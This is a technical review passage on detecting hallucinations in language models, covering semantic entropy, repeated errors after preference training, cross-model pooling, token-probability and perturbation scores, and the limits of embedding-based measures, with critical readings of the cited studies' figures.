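Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini). These models are more recent, though not the latest. They used seven datasets and usually drew ten answers per question at temperature 1. When a model got a question wrong, its samples formed a single cluster in 39% of cases on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and in up to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51 on four datasets and about 0.62 on the other three.

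The 99% figure overstates how often the models repeated an error. Pawar and colleagues put two summaries in the same cluster if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Summaries of the same text can easily meet that threshold even when they differ on a name or a number. Von Neumann entropy, which uses the similarities directly instead of forming clusters, scored 0.750 on GPT-5.4's summaries, against 0.492 for semantic entropy. The summaries therefore differed in a way that helped to reveal errors, but the clustering discarded that difference. On GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, however, von Neumann entropy scored only 0.468.

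These results show that single-cluster errors remain common, but they don't test the trend with model size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) provides more direct evidence on recent training methods. Using 74,944 samples, Althoubi compared the same models with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. The difference persisted in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong, so it wasn't simply due to reasoning solving the easier problems.

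### Preference training and the variety of answers

Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first train a base model to continue text, then train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that people or other models prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for this last stage, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

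This later training can turn a varying error into a repeated one. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes an error that both Llama 3-8B and its instruction-tuned version made on a medical dataset. Only the tuned version gave the same wrong answer consistently.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured the loss of variety by drawing ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 40% of the questions when Liu compared them by shared pairs of adjacent characters, and on 79% when Liu used sentence embeddings. Both percentages include questions that the model answered correctly, so they are not rates of repeated error.

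When the character measure puts all of a question's sampled answers in one cluster, semantic entropy is 0, so its AUROC on these questions is exactly 0.500. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the default answer, had an AUROC of 0.603. A language model with 3 billion parameters labelled the answers, and its labels agreed only moderately with TruthfulQA's reference answers (a kappa of 0.49).

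To find which stage of training reduces variety, Liu compared models from successive stages on the first 200 questions, using the character measure.

| Model | Questions with one cluster | Average clusters per ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, fully trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
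| The same after DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama 3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| The same after DPO and reinforcement learning (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the loss of variety and supervised fine-tuning does not, but the table only weakly supports this. For Mistral, the average number of clusters fell by about as much during supervised fine-tuning (0.65) as during DPO (0.62). For Llama, the average rose in the last stage, and the 0.5% represents a single question. Only Qwen3 lost much variety, and its developers haven't released a model from between the stages.

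The size of the effect also depends heavily on how the answers are clustered. On the same 200 questions, 28.5% of Qwen3's batches formed a single cluster under the character measure, but only 6% to 9% did under three entailment models. In batches that formed a single cluster under the embeddings, only 19% of answer pairs entailed each other. Liu attributes this to answers that make the same point with different details, which is plausible because mutual entailment is a strict test for long answers.

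The embeddings may group answers together too readily, however. For Mistral 7B, the character measure put all the sampled answers in one cluster on 1% of 200 questions, while two sentence encoders did so on 78% and 92% of the first 50. The two encoders' cluster counts per question were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.033). Liu treats this as independent confirmation, but two good measures of the same property should agree on which questions have it.

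In checks on the clustering thresholds, Liu also reports that the single-cluster rate rises from 28% to 55% as the required character similarity rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement can split clusters but never merge them, so these figures can't be right as labelled. When Liu raised the maximum answer length from 40 to 200 tokens, Qwen3's single-cluster rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 8%.

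The comparison of the two Qwen3 models is good evidence that training after the base stage can make answers much more alike. It doesn't establish how often all the answers to a question have the same meaning. Estimates for fully trained models range from 0.5% to 92%, depending on the model and the clustering method. Raising the temperature doesn't restore much variety, as the answers to 38% of questions still formed a single cluster at a temperature of 1.5.

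### Reading a second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues propose having a second model read the question and the first model's answer. One probe predicts errors from the first model's internal states and another from the second model's. The final score is

(1 − λ) × first probe + λ × second probe,

where they choose λ between 0 and 1 on separate labelled data. On repeated errors in SciQ, adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.866 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 0.747 to 0.812 for Qwen2.5-14B.

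They also compared several choices of second model for Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe reached 0.825.

| Second model | Second probe alone | Both probes | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

The small Llama model adds some information that Qwen2.5-7B lacks, since the two probes together do better than either alone. With the large models, nearly all of the gain comes from the second probe. For Qwen2.5-72B, λ is 1, so the first model's internal states contribute nothing.

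A probe on the second model needs only the text of the answer, so it could also check a commercial model. The method still requires labelled examples and an open second model, but only one pass through that model instead of a batch of new answers. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B's two probes on TriviaQA and tested them on SciQ, the combination still reached 0.829.

### Pooling answers from several models

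If several models answer the same question, one model's repeated error can show up as disagreement with the others. Suppose one model always answers "Stockholm" and two others always answer "Cambridge". Each model's answers have a semantic entropy of 0, but an equal mixture of all three models' answers has an entropy of 0.64, and a majority vote returns "Cambridge".

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, tested this with 15 open models on 11 sets of multiple-choice and mathematical questions. They compared about 40 answers, divided equally among the members of a team, with the same number of answers from one member. The table gives the average relative improvement for 586 teams of strong models with similar abilities.

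| Compared with | Accuracy of the vote | AUROC of the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The best member | +1.3% | +1.8% |
| The median member | +3.7% | +5.6% |

If the best member has an AUROC of 0.75, an improvement of 1.8% raises it by only about 0.014, but 92% of these teams had a higher AUROC than their best member. The comparison with the median member is more relevant if you don't know in advance which model will do best. Pooling needs only text and no more samples than an ordinary batch.

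The advantage over the best member became more reliable as the teams' average ability increased. Till and colleagues suggest that stronger models repeat their errors more often because those errors are less random, which leaves more errors for another model to correct. This fits the trend Tan and colleagues found, but Till and colleagues did not measure repeated errors directly.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

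Pooling and a second model's internal states are both less useful if models share their errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

A low overlap can mean that the second model usually answers correctly. If Llama were right on 80% of these questions and repeated Qwen's answer on half of the rest, the overlap would be 10%. Two models could therefore share few errors overall and still agree often when both are wrong.

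Several studies find that different models agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models in one collection of test results and 71 in another. Pairs of models agreed substantially when both were wrong, and accurate models agreed more than inaccurate ones. In the larger collection, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for those with the same architecture, after adjusting for other features. Choosing models from different developers should therefore reduce shared errors, but choosing only the strongest models may make them more common.

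*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models get a legal question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors help to explain this gap, but weak models outvoting strong ones could also contribute to it.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but if each question has four options, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. Multiple-choice questions also make shared errors more likely, because there are only a few wrong answers to choose from, and one may look especially convincing.

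*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts, rather than multiple-choice answers, from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between each pair of models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared false beliefs, because the outcome itself affects every model's error. If three forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, they all have the same error, even if none of them has a fact wrong.

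*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit by Ding in which confident errors in free-text answers recurred across providers. Agreement between models is therefore better evidence that an answer is true than agreement within one model, but doesn't guarantee it. The studies don't yet report how often two models that are both wrong on a free-text question give the same wrong answer, which would be the most useful figure.

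### Token probabilities

A batch of identical answers shows that the answer is very likely under the model, but not how likely. All ten samples will match 74% of the time if the answer's probability is 0.97, and 99.9% of the time if it is 0.9999. Token probabilities can distinguish these two cases even when every sample is the same.

Pawar and colleagues combine such information from all the samples in a score called TopK:

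TopK = (1/N) Σ H_i + Var(ℓ_i).

Here H_i is the average entropy over the k most probable tokens at each position of answer i, and ℓ_i is the average log probability of that answer's tokens. The second term measures how much the model's confidence varies between samples. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate per token, so H_i was 0 and only the second term remained. Even so, TopK had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all seven datasets, with values from 0.560 to 0.812.

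Among single-cluster batches, wrong answers had a higher median TopK score than correct ones on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer. That share would be about 50% if the score were uninformative, so TopK is quite useful on some datasets and useless on others.

Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers that combine token probabilities with the spread of the answers. These classifiers had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, but they need labelled examples from the same kind of task. The datasets had at most 200 questions each, and on every dataset the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

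Token probabilities can also mislead in reasoning models. Althoubi found that, in the same model, answers with a higher log probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning switched off but more likely to be wrong with it switched on. A threshold tuned in one mode could therefore favour wrong answers in the other. Like all methods that use token probabilities, TopK cannot be used if the provider returns only text.

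### Sensitivity to small perturbations

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose that a model stores a well-supported fact more robustly than a memorised error, even if it gives both with equal confidence. Their test works as follows:

1. Take the model's default answer and identify the main name in it, such as "Stockholm".
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on that name, which describes how small changes to the parameters in the model's last block would affect the name's probability.
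3. Add random noise to the embeddings of the question's tokens inside the model, and compute the gradient g′ again.
4. Calculate the score ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)). A high score means that the noise changed the direction of a large gradient, which counts as a sign of error.

To test the method on repeated errors, Liew and colleagues drew five answers per question at temperature 1 and kept only questions whose answers were consistent, whether right or wrong. The table compares the AUROC of their score with that of semantic entropy and that of the best of the six baselines, which include semantic entropy.

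| Model and dataset | Perturbation | Semantic entropy | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.687 |
| Llama 2-7B, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Llama 2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3-8B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.592 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.715 | 0.761 |

Perturbation scores highest in every comparison, but its lead exceeds 0.03 only on SQuAD. The consistency filter also seems to have let through some batches whose answers differ in meaning. If every batch had a single meaning, discrete semantic entropy would score 0.5, but it scores 0.761 on Natural Questions with Llama 3-8B, where it is the best baseline. The test is therefore easier than Tan and colleagues' test.

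The theoretical justification is incomplete too. The theorem that links the gradient to the robustness of a fact assumes that the gradient without noise is zero. But the score is a product that includes the length of that gradient, so under this assumption the score would be zero for every answer.

The method needs an answer that contains a name. It also needs the model's gradients, which rules out commercial models. Liew and colleagues warn that it may flag rare but true facts, because a model may have memorised these in the same fragile way as an error.

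### Rewording the question

Testing a model with reworded questions requires only text input and output. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined whether a wrong answer persists after changes to the wording of the question, the instructions and the sampling settings. They tested Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions.

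With ten rewordings, 62% of the wrong answers became correct under at least one of these changes, and 36% stayed wrong under all of them. For the remaining 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. Kim and colleagues call an error that persists under every change a "confabulation", which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.

The distinction predicts which errors existing methods can correct. Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the detected errors when some rewording could recover the answer, but only 3.9% when none could. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

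Despite the figure of 62%, rewording usually doesn't produce the right answer. On a typical question of this kind, Gemma answered only 17% of 30 rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. If 3 of 20 reworded questions produce "Cambridge" and 17 produce "Stockholm", the disagreement is a sign that something may be wrong, but the central answer is still "Stockholm".

Kim and colleagues also started from all confident errors, not just those a model repeats in every sample. Ordinary sampling might therefore have revealed some of the 62% without any rewording.

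Adding an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" had a larger effect on persistent errors. Their share fell from 36% to 4%, while the share of errors with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A single expression of uncertainty under any tested condition moves an error into that second group, so the model may still answer confidently most of the time. Using this for detection would also require measuring how often rewording or the extra instruction unsettles correct answers, since each such case would be a false alarm.

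## When does distance between embeddings fail to track truth?

Distance between embeddings is a poor guide to truth when a factual error barely changes the text, when several different answers are all correct, or when a long answer makes many claims. Encoders respond mainly to topic and wording, so an answer with the wrong dose can lie closer to the correct answer than a correct paraphrase does. How badly this distorts a score depends on the encoder. In one test on long answers, the same measure of spread explained 27% of the variation in accuracy with one encoder and none with another.

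### Small changes that alter the meaning

"Take 50 mg twice a day" and "Take 500 mg twice a day" share nearly all their words, as do most sentences and their negations. An encoder may give such a pair almost the same embedding, but place "One 50 mg tablet each morning and evening" further from the first sentence, even though those two agree.

Suppose two answers have a cosine similarity of 0.98 if they differ only in the dose, and 0.8 if they differ in wording. A batch of 20 might then look like this:

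| Answer | Count | Average similarity to the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mg (correct), first wording | 6 | 0.932 |
| 50 mg (correct), second wording | 6 | 0.860 |
| 500 mg (wrong), first wording | 8 | 0.934 |

The correct dose, 50 mg, appears in 60% of the answers, but the most central answer is wrong. This couldn't happen in the simplified model used earlier, where all answers with the same meaning have the same embedding. Counting answers by meaning would return 50 mg by 12 votes to 8.

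Scores for a whole batch have the same problem. With these similarities, a batch of ten answers of 50 mg and ten of 500 mg, all in the same wording, has a mean squared distance from the centroid of 0.01. A batch of twenty correct answers split evenly between the two wordings has a mean squared distance of 0.1, so it looks ten times as uncertain even though it contains no errors.

### Wrong answers that resemble their source

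Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether similarity can reveal errors in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents found by a search. A hallucination here is an answer that the documents don't support. Sinha averaged three scores: the distance between the answer's embedding and that of the nearest document, an entailment model's estimate of how poorly the documents support the answer's least supported sentence, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the documents.

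Sinha set the threshold using conformal prediction, which takes a set of known hallucinations and chooses the threshold that 95% of them exceed. If new hallucinations come from the same distribution, the detector will catch about 95% of those too. The drawback is the share of faithful answers that it flags by mistake.

| Test set | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
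|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's biographies from the SelfCheckGPT study | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, on questions, summaries and data | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

A score unrelated to truth would flag about 95% of the faithful answers at this setting, so the results on RAGTruth and HaluEval are close to chance. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 faithful answers and has a confidence interval of 77% to 95%. The WikiBio figure is much less certain, because only about 19 of the 238 biographies count as faithful.

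With such a high detection target, the result depends on the few hallucinations that look least suspicious. But lowering the target didn't help on HaluEval, where a threshold that caught 81% of the hallucinations still flagged 90% of the faithful answers. A larger encoder from OpenAI, with 3,072 dimensions, also flagged every faithful answer at the original target.

Other methods did better than the embedding score on the same data. A combination of two entailment models caught 93% of the hallucinations and flagged 57% of the faithful answers. GPT-4o mini, asked to compare the answer with the document, caught 67% of the hallucinations and flagged 7% of the faithful answers. Sinha estimates that the embedding score would flag about 78% of the faithful answers if it were set to catch 67% of the hallucinations.

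Sinha read 30 examples each from WikiBio and HaluEval to find out why the datasets differ. In WikiBio, 73% of the hallucinations were invented biographical facts, whereas 87% of those in HaluEval were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. Sinha concludes that preference training makes errors harder to detect by similarity. The comparison can't establish this, because WikiBio contains whole biographies and HaluEval contains answers that ChatGPT was told to make wrong.

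None of these tests measures spread across samples. Two answers that each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a document can have any similarity from 0.28 to 1 to each other, so wrong answers can all resemble the source and still be scattered. The tests do suggest, though, that encoders may miss the details that make an answer wrong. If so, samples split between a right answer and a subtly wrong one would have little spread. Measuring the distance between HaluEval's paired right and wrong answers would test this directly.

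Embeddings do appear to hold some information about HaluEval's errors. *Semantic Grounding Index* (Marin, 2025) divides the angle between the answer and the question by the angle between the answer and the source. Wrong answers tended to stay close to the question, and the difference between wrong and correct answers was large with all five encoders tested. This could partly reflect how ChatGPT writes deliberate errors, for example by repeating more of the question.

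### Distance from the truth is not distance from consensus

In medicine, the errors that deceive readers may also be the ones closest to the truth. In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model write wrong answers to 10,000 medical research questions and told it to keep them similar to the correct answers. Three other models then judged which answer in each pair was more accurate. An error counted as hard if all three chose it over the correct answer, and easy if only one did. GPT-4o, which was not one of the three, detected easy errors with an F1 score of 0.844 and hard ones with 0.625.

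In a separate analysis, Pandit and colleagues generated 50 wrong answers per question and grouped them by mutual entailment. Groups that fooled the detectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.715 to the correct answer, compared with 0.696 for the others. Their average Euclidean distance from the correct answer was 0.714, compared with 0.750. These differences are statistically significant but small, so distance from the correct answer only slightly indicates how likely a wrong answer is to fool a detector.

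Correct answers almost never fell into the same group as wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that the wrong answers differ in meaning, but mutual entailment would probably also separate many pairs of correct answers of this length.

MedHallu measures the distance from each wrong answer to a known correct one. A detector that works from samples has no known correct answer, so it can only measure an answer's distance from the other answers. If most of the Meitner answers were "Stockholm", the correct answer, "Cambridge", would be far from the consensus.

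The same objection applies to *A novel hallucination classification framework* (Zavhorodnii, Dehtiarov and Konovalenko, 2025). The researchers had Llama 3.1 write a correct answer and a deliberate fabrication for each of 500 questions. They embedded these and the reference answers, then reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The centroid of the correct answers was 2.4 to 2.9 units from the centroid of the references, while the centroid of the fabrications was 5.7 to 5.9 units away.

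Each of these centroids averages answers to 500 unrelated questions, so it isn't the consensus on any of them. Averaging also removes most of what makes an individual answer wrong. If the 500 fabrications differed from the correct answers by vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions, the average difference would have a length of about 0.04. Two different prompts could easily produce a shared difference in style, which wouldn't cancel out. UMAP doesn't preserve distances between separate groups, so a gap twice as wide on its map may not be twice as wide in the original space.

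### Different answers that are all correct

Distance between embeddings can fail to track truth when a question has several correct answers. For example, Berlin, Stockholm and Vienna are all correct answers to "In which city did Lise Meitner do research?" If a model answers "Berlin" ten times and "Stockholm" ten times, its sampled error rate is 0, but the batch has the same spread as one that is half right and half wrong. Answer-level scores have the same problem. If the batch instead had 15 answers of "Berlin", four of "Stockholm" and one of "Vienna", the "Vienna" answer would look the most suspicious even though it is correct.

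Ambiguous questions can also produce such batches, since each sample may answer a different reading. One possible remedy is to detect the ambiguity first. Phillips and colleagues tested this on 3,202 CLAMBER queries that annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. As Li and colleagues did with Semantic Volume, they varied the question instead of the answer. They measured ambiguity by the spread of 20 rewrites of each query, on the theory that an unclear question allows more varied rewrites.

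| AUROC for ambiguity | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Volume | 0.617 | 0.612 | 0.591 | 0.549 |
| Asking the model | 0.585 | 0.601 | 0.571 | 0.620 |
| Semantic Volume | 0.558 | 0.544 | 0.553 | 0.510 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.481 | 0.538 | 0.493 | 0.580 |

Geometric Volume was the best method for three of the four models, but its average of 0.592 is slightly below the 0.594 from asking the model. Its F1 score of 0.825 for GPT-3.5 Turbo is hard to reconcile with its AUROC of 0.612. If about half the queries are ambiguous, an F1 that high would normally go with an AUROC of at least 0.75.

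The test never embeds an answer, so it can't show how often ambiguity makes correct answers look like errors. In principle, a system could measure the spread of both the rewrites and the answers, and ask the user for clarification when both vary. But with an AUROC near 0.6, it would often ask about clear questions and miss ambiguous ones.

### One vector for many claims

A 500-word biography may contain 40 separate claims, all represented by one embedding. Suppose each claim adds a vector of the same length at right angles to the others, and the embedding points in the direction of their sum. If one true claim is replaced with a false one, the new embedding still has a cosine similarity of 39/40, or 0.975, with the original. In a one-claim answer, the same replacement would reduce the similarity to 0.

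Spread can still indicate how reliable a long answer is overall, because a model that knows little about its subject will vary many claims at once. Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025) test this in *Embedding Trust* with a score they call semantic isotropy. They sample 10 or 20 answers of about 500 words at temperature 0.7 and compute the von Neumann entropy directly from the cosine similarities between the answers' embeddings. Kernel Language Entropy uses the same entropy but does not compute it directly from these similarities. Dividing the entropy by log N, its maximum for N answers, gives a score from 0 to 1.

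Unlike the earlier tests of detection, this one measures how well the score predicts the share of true claims in a topic's sampled answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that share for each topic and report R², the proportion of its variation that a straight-line fit explains. GPT-4.1 mini splits each answer into segments and checks them against the topic's Wikipedia article. Other models labelled the segments several times, and their majority verdict matched 76% to 91% of GPT-4.1 mini's labels, but people didn't check the labels.

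The table gives R² for two of the three models tested. LUQ-Atomic, the strongest earlier method, compares answers claim by claim. The columns for the weakest and strongest encoders show the lowest and highest results among the 13 encoders.

| Topics and model | Semantic entropy | LUQ-Atomic | Isotropy, weakest encoder | Isotropy, strongest encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA topics, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
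| TriviaQA topics, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Biographies, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Biographies, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Book summaries, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Semantic entropy explains almost nothing in most of these tests, probably because two 500-word answers rarely entail each other, whether or not they are accurate. Isotropy does much better on biographies, but on TriviaQA topics with GPT-4.1 mini it is weak with every encoder. The team attributes this to the model's style, which stays uniform even when the content is made up.

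The labels also affect the comparison. When Bhardwaj and colleagues scored the biographies with FactScore, an older method that checks each atomic fact against a reference, LUQ-Atomic's R² for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.66. This was about the same as isotropy with OpenAI's encoders (0.65), but lower than isotropy with the best encoder (0.75).

They also report AUROCs of about 0.95 for book summaries and 0.90 for biographies, which measure how well the score separates topics where more than half the claims are true from the rest. If the two groups were equal in size, an R² of around 0.4 would normally correspond to an AUROC of about 0.8. The groups may therefore be very uneven, with the smaller one made up of extreme cases that are easy to recognise.

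Performance changed little between 125 and 1,000 words for most encoders. But the shorter texts were the openings of 1,000-word answers, so this doesn't show how well the method works on complete short answers.

### What remains when the final answer is fixed

For long solutions to reasoning problems, the distance between whole texts may mostly reflect whether they end with the same answer. Zollicoffer and colleagues examined this by changing the sampled solutions in two separate ways. In one test, they replaced every final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. In the other, they deleted the steps that state the answer. Each solution kept its original label, so a detector could succeed only if the reasoning itself contained information about the error.

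The next table gives AUROCs for two embedding scores, Semantic Embedding Uncertainty and cosine similarity, averaged over five models with ten solutions per problem.

| Problems | Embedding Uncertainty, answer corrected | Embedding Uncertainty, answer deleted | Cosine similarity, answer corrected | Cosine similarity, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
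| GPQA (science) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| MATH-500 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Causal reasoning | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Outside mathematics, both scores are close to chance. The reasoning still contains some usable information, since a score built without embeddings, from features such as hedging words, step lengths and shared vocabulary, averaged 0.64 to 0.72 with the answers corrected.

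These tests suggest that embedding a whole solution adds little to comparing the final answers. This agrees with the MATH500 experiments, in which embedding only the final answers worked better. The tests don't show that relying on final answers is a fault, since these are often the best evidence available. The results apply less to biographies, because factual prose has no final answer to replace.

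### Comparing answers claim by claim

Splitting a long answer into claims avoids representing them all with one vector. SelfCheckGPT splits answers into sentences, and FactSelfCheck splits them into facts. LUQ-Atomic extracts the facts from each answer, uses an entailment model to check whether the other answers support them, and averages the results.

That average brings back part of the problem, because one doubtful claim barely lowers it. If all the other answers support 39 of 40 claims and only 30% of those answers support the last claim, the average support is still 0.98. The system can identify the doubtful claim only if it keeps a separate score for each claim, which isotropy cannot provide.

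Claim-level methods also need far more computation. For 20 answers of 500 words, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 302 seconds for LUQ-Atomic and 1.8 seconds for isotropy. They left out another method, which links each distinct claim to the answers that support it, because it would have needed 6,000 calls to a language model per topic. Ten answers typically contained over 600 distinct claims. They suggest using isotropy as a first filter and checking individual claims only where the spread is high, but an isolated error in an otherwise stable answer would pass the filter.

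Repeated sampling may be unnecessary if a model's internal states are accessible. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues use those states to predict errors in long answers. They report results comparable to those of multi-sample methods while using only a single answer.

### How much depends on the encoder?

On short answers, changing the encoder sometimes makes little difference. Nguyen and colleagues compared three encoders with 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions, using answers from Falcon3-7B. On GPQA, their dispersion scores and the mean squared distance did 1.4% to 2.1% worse with the larger encoders. On SVAMP, the version weighted by the model's probabilities varied by at most 0.2%. But one model and two datasets are weak evidence that the method is robust, especially since the two encoders in Liu's experiments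 gave such different results.

The differences are much larger for long answers. In Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner's detailed results, only Nomic v1, a small open encoder, beat LUQ-Atomic in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA topics, 10 of the 13 encoders did worse than LUQ-Atomic with GPT-4.1 mini's answers, and two did worse with Llama's. These results contradict the blog post accompanying *Embedding Trust*, where the three researchers write that "any embedding model works" and that even the weakest encoder beats LUQ-Atomic on every dataset.

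The choice of encoder affected R² more than the formula for spread did. On TriviaQA topics with answers from Phi 3.5 Mini, R² ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 across encoders, while replacing von Neumann entropy with a log determinant changed it by at most 0.04.

Size is a poor guide to choosing one. The table shows R² for Llama's answers with three encoders from the same family.

| Encoder | TriviaQA topics | Biographies | Book summaries |
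|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The largest of these had the lowest R² of all 13 encoders on TriviaQA topics and the highest on book summaries. How an encoder turns a text into one vector may also matter. Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged over all the tokens for Nomic v1 but used only the last token for the other open encoders, so the averaging may partly explain Nomic's steadier results.

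The best encoder varies with the material, so reporting the best result from 13 encoders overstates what a user could expect without labelled data for choosing one. A user can still rule out an unsuitable encoder with a small test on correct answers from the intended subject. The test makes two versions of each answer, one reworded and one with a single fact changed. If changing the fact moves the embedding less than rewording does, the encoder is likely to make differences in style look like disagreement about the facts.
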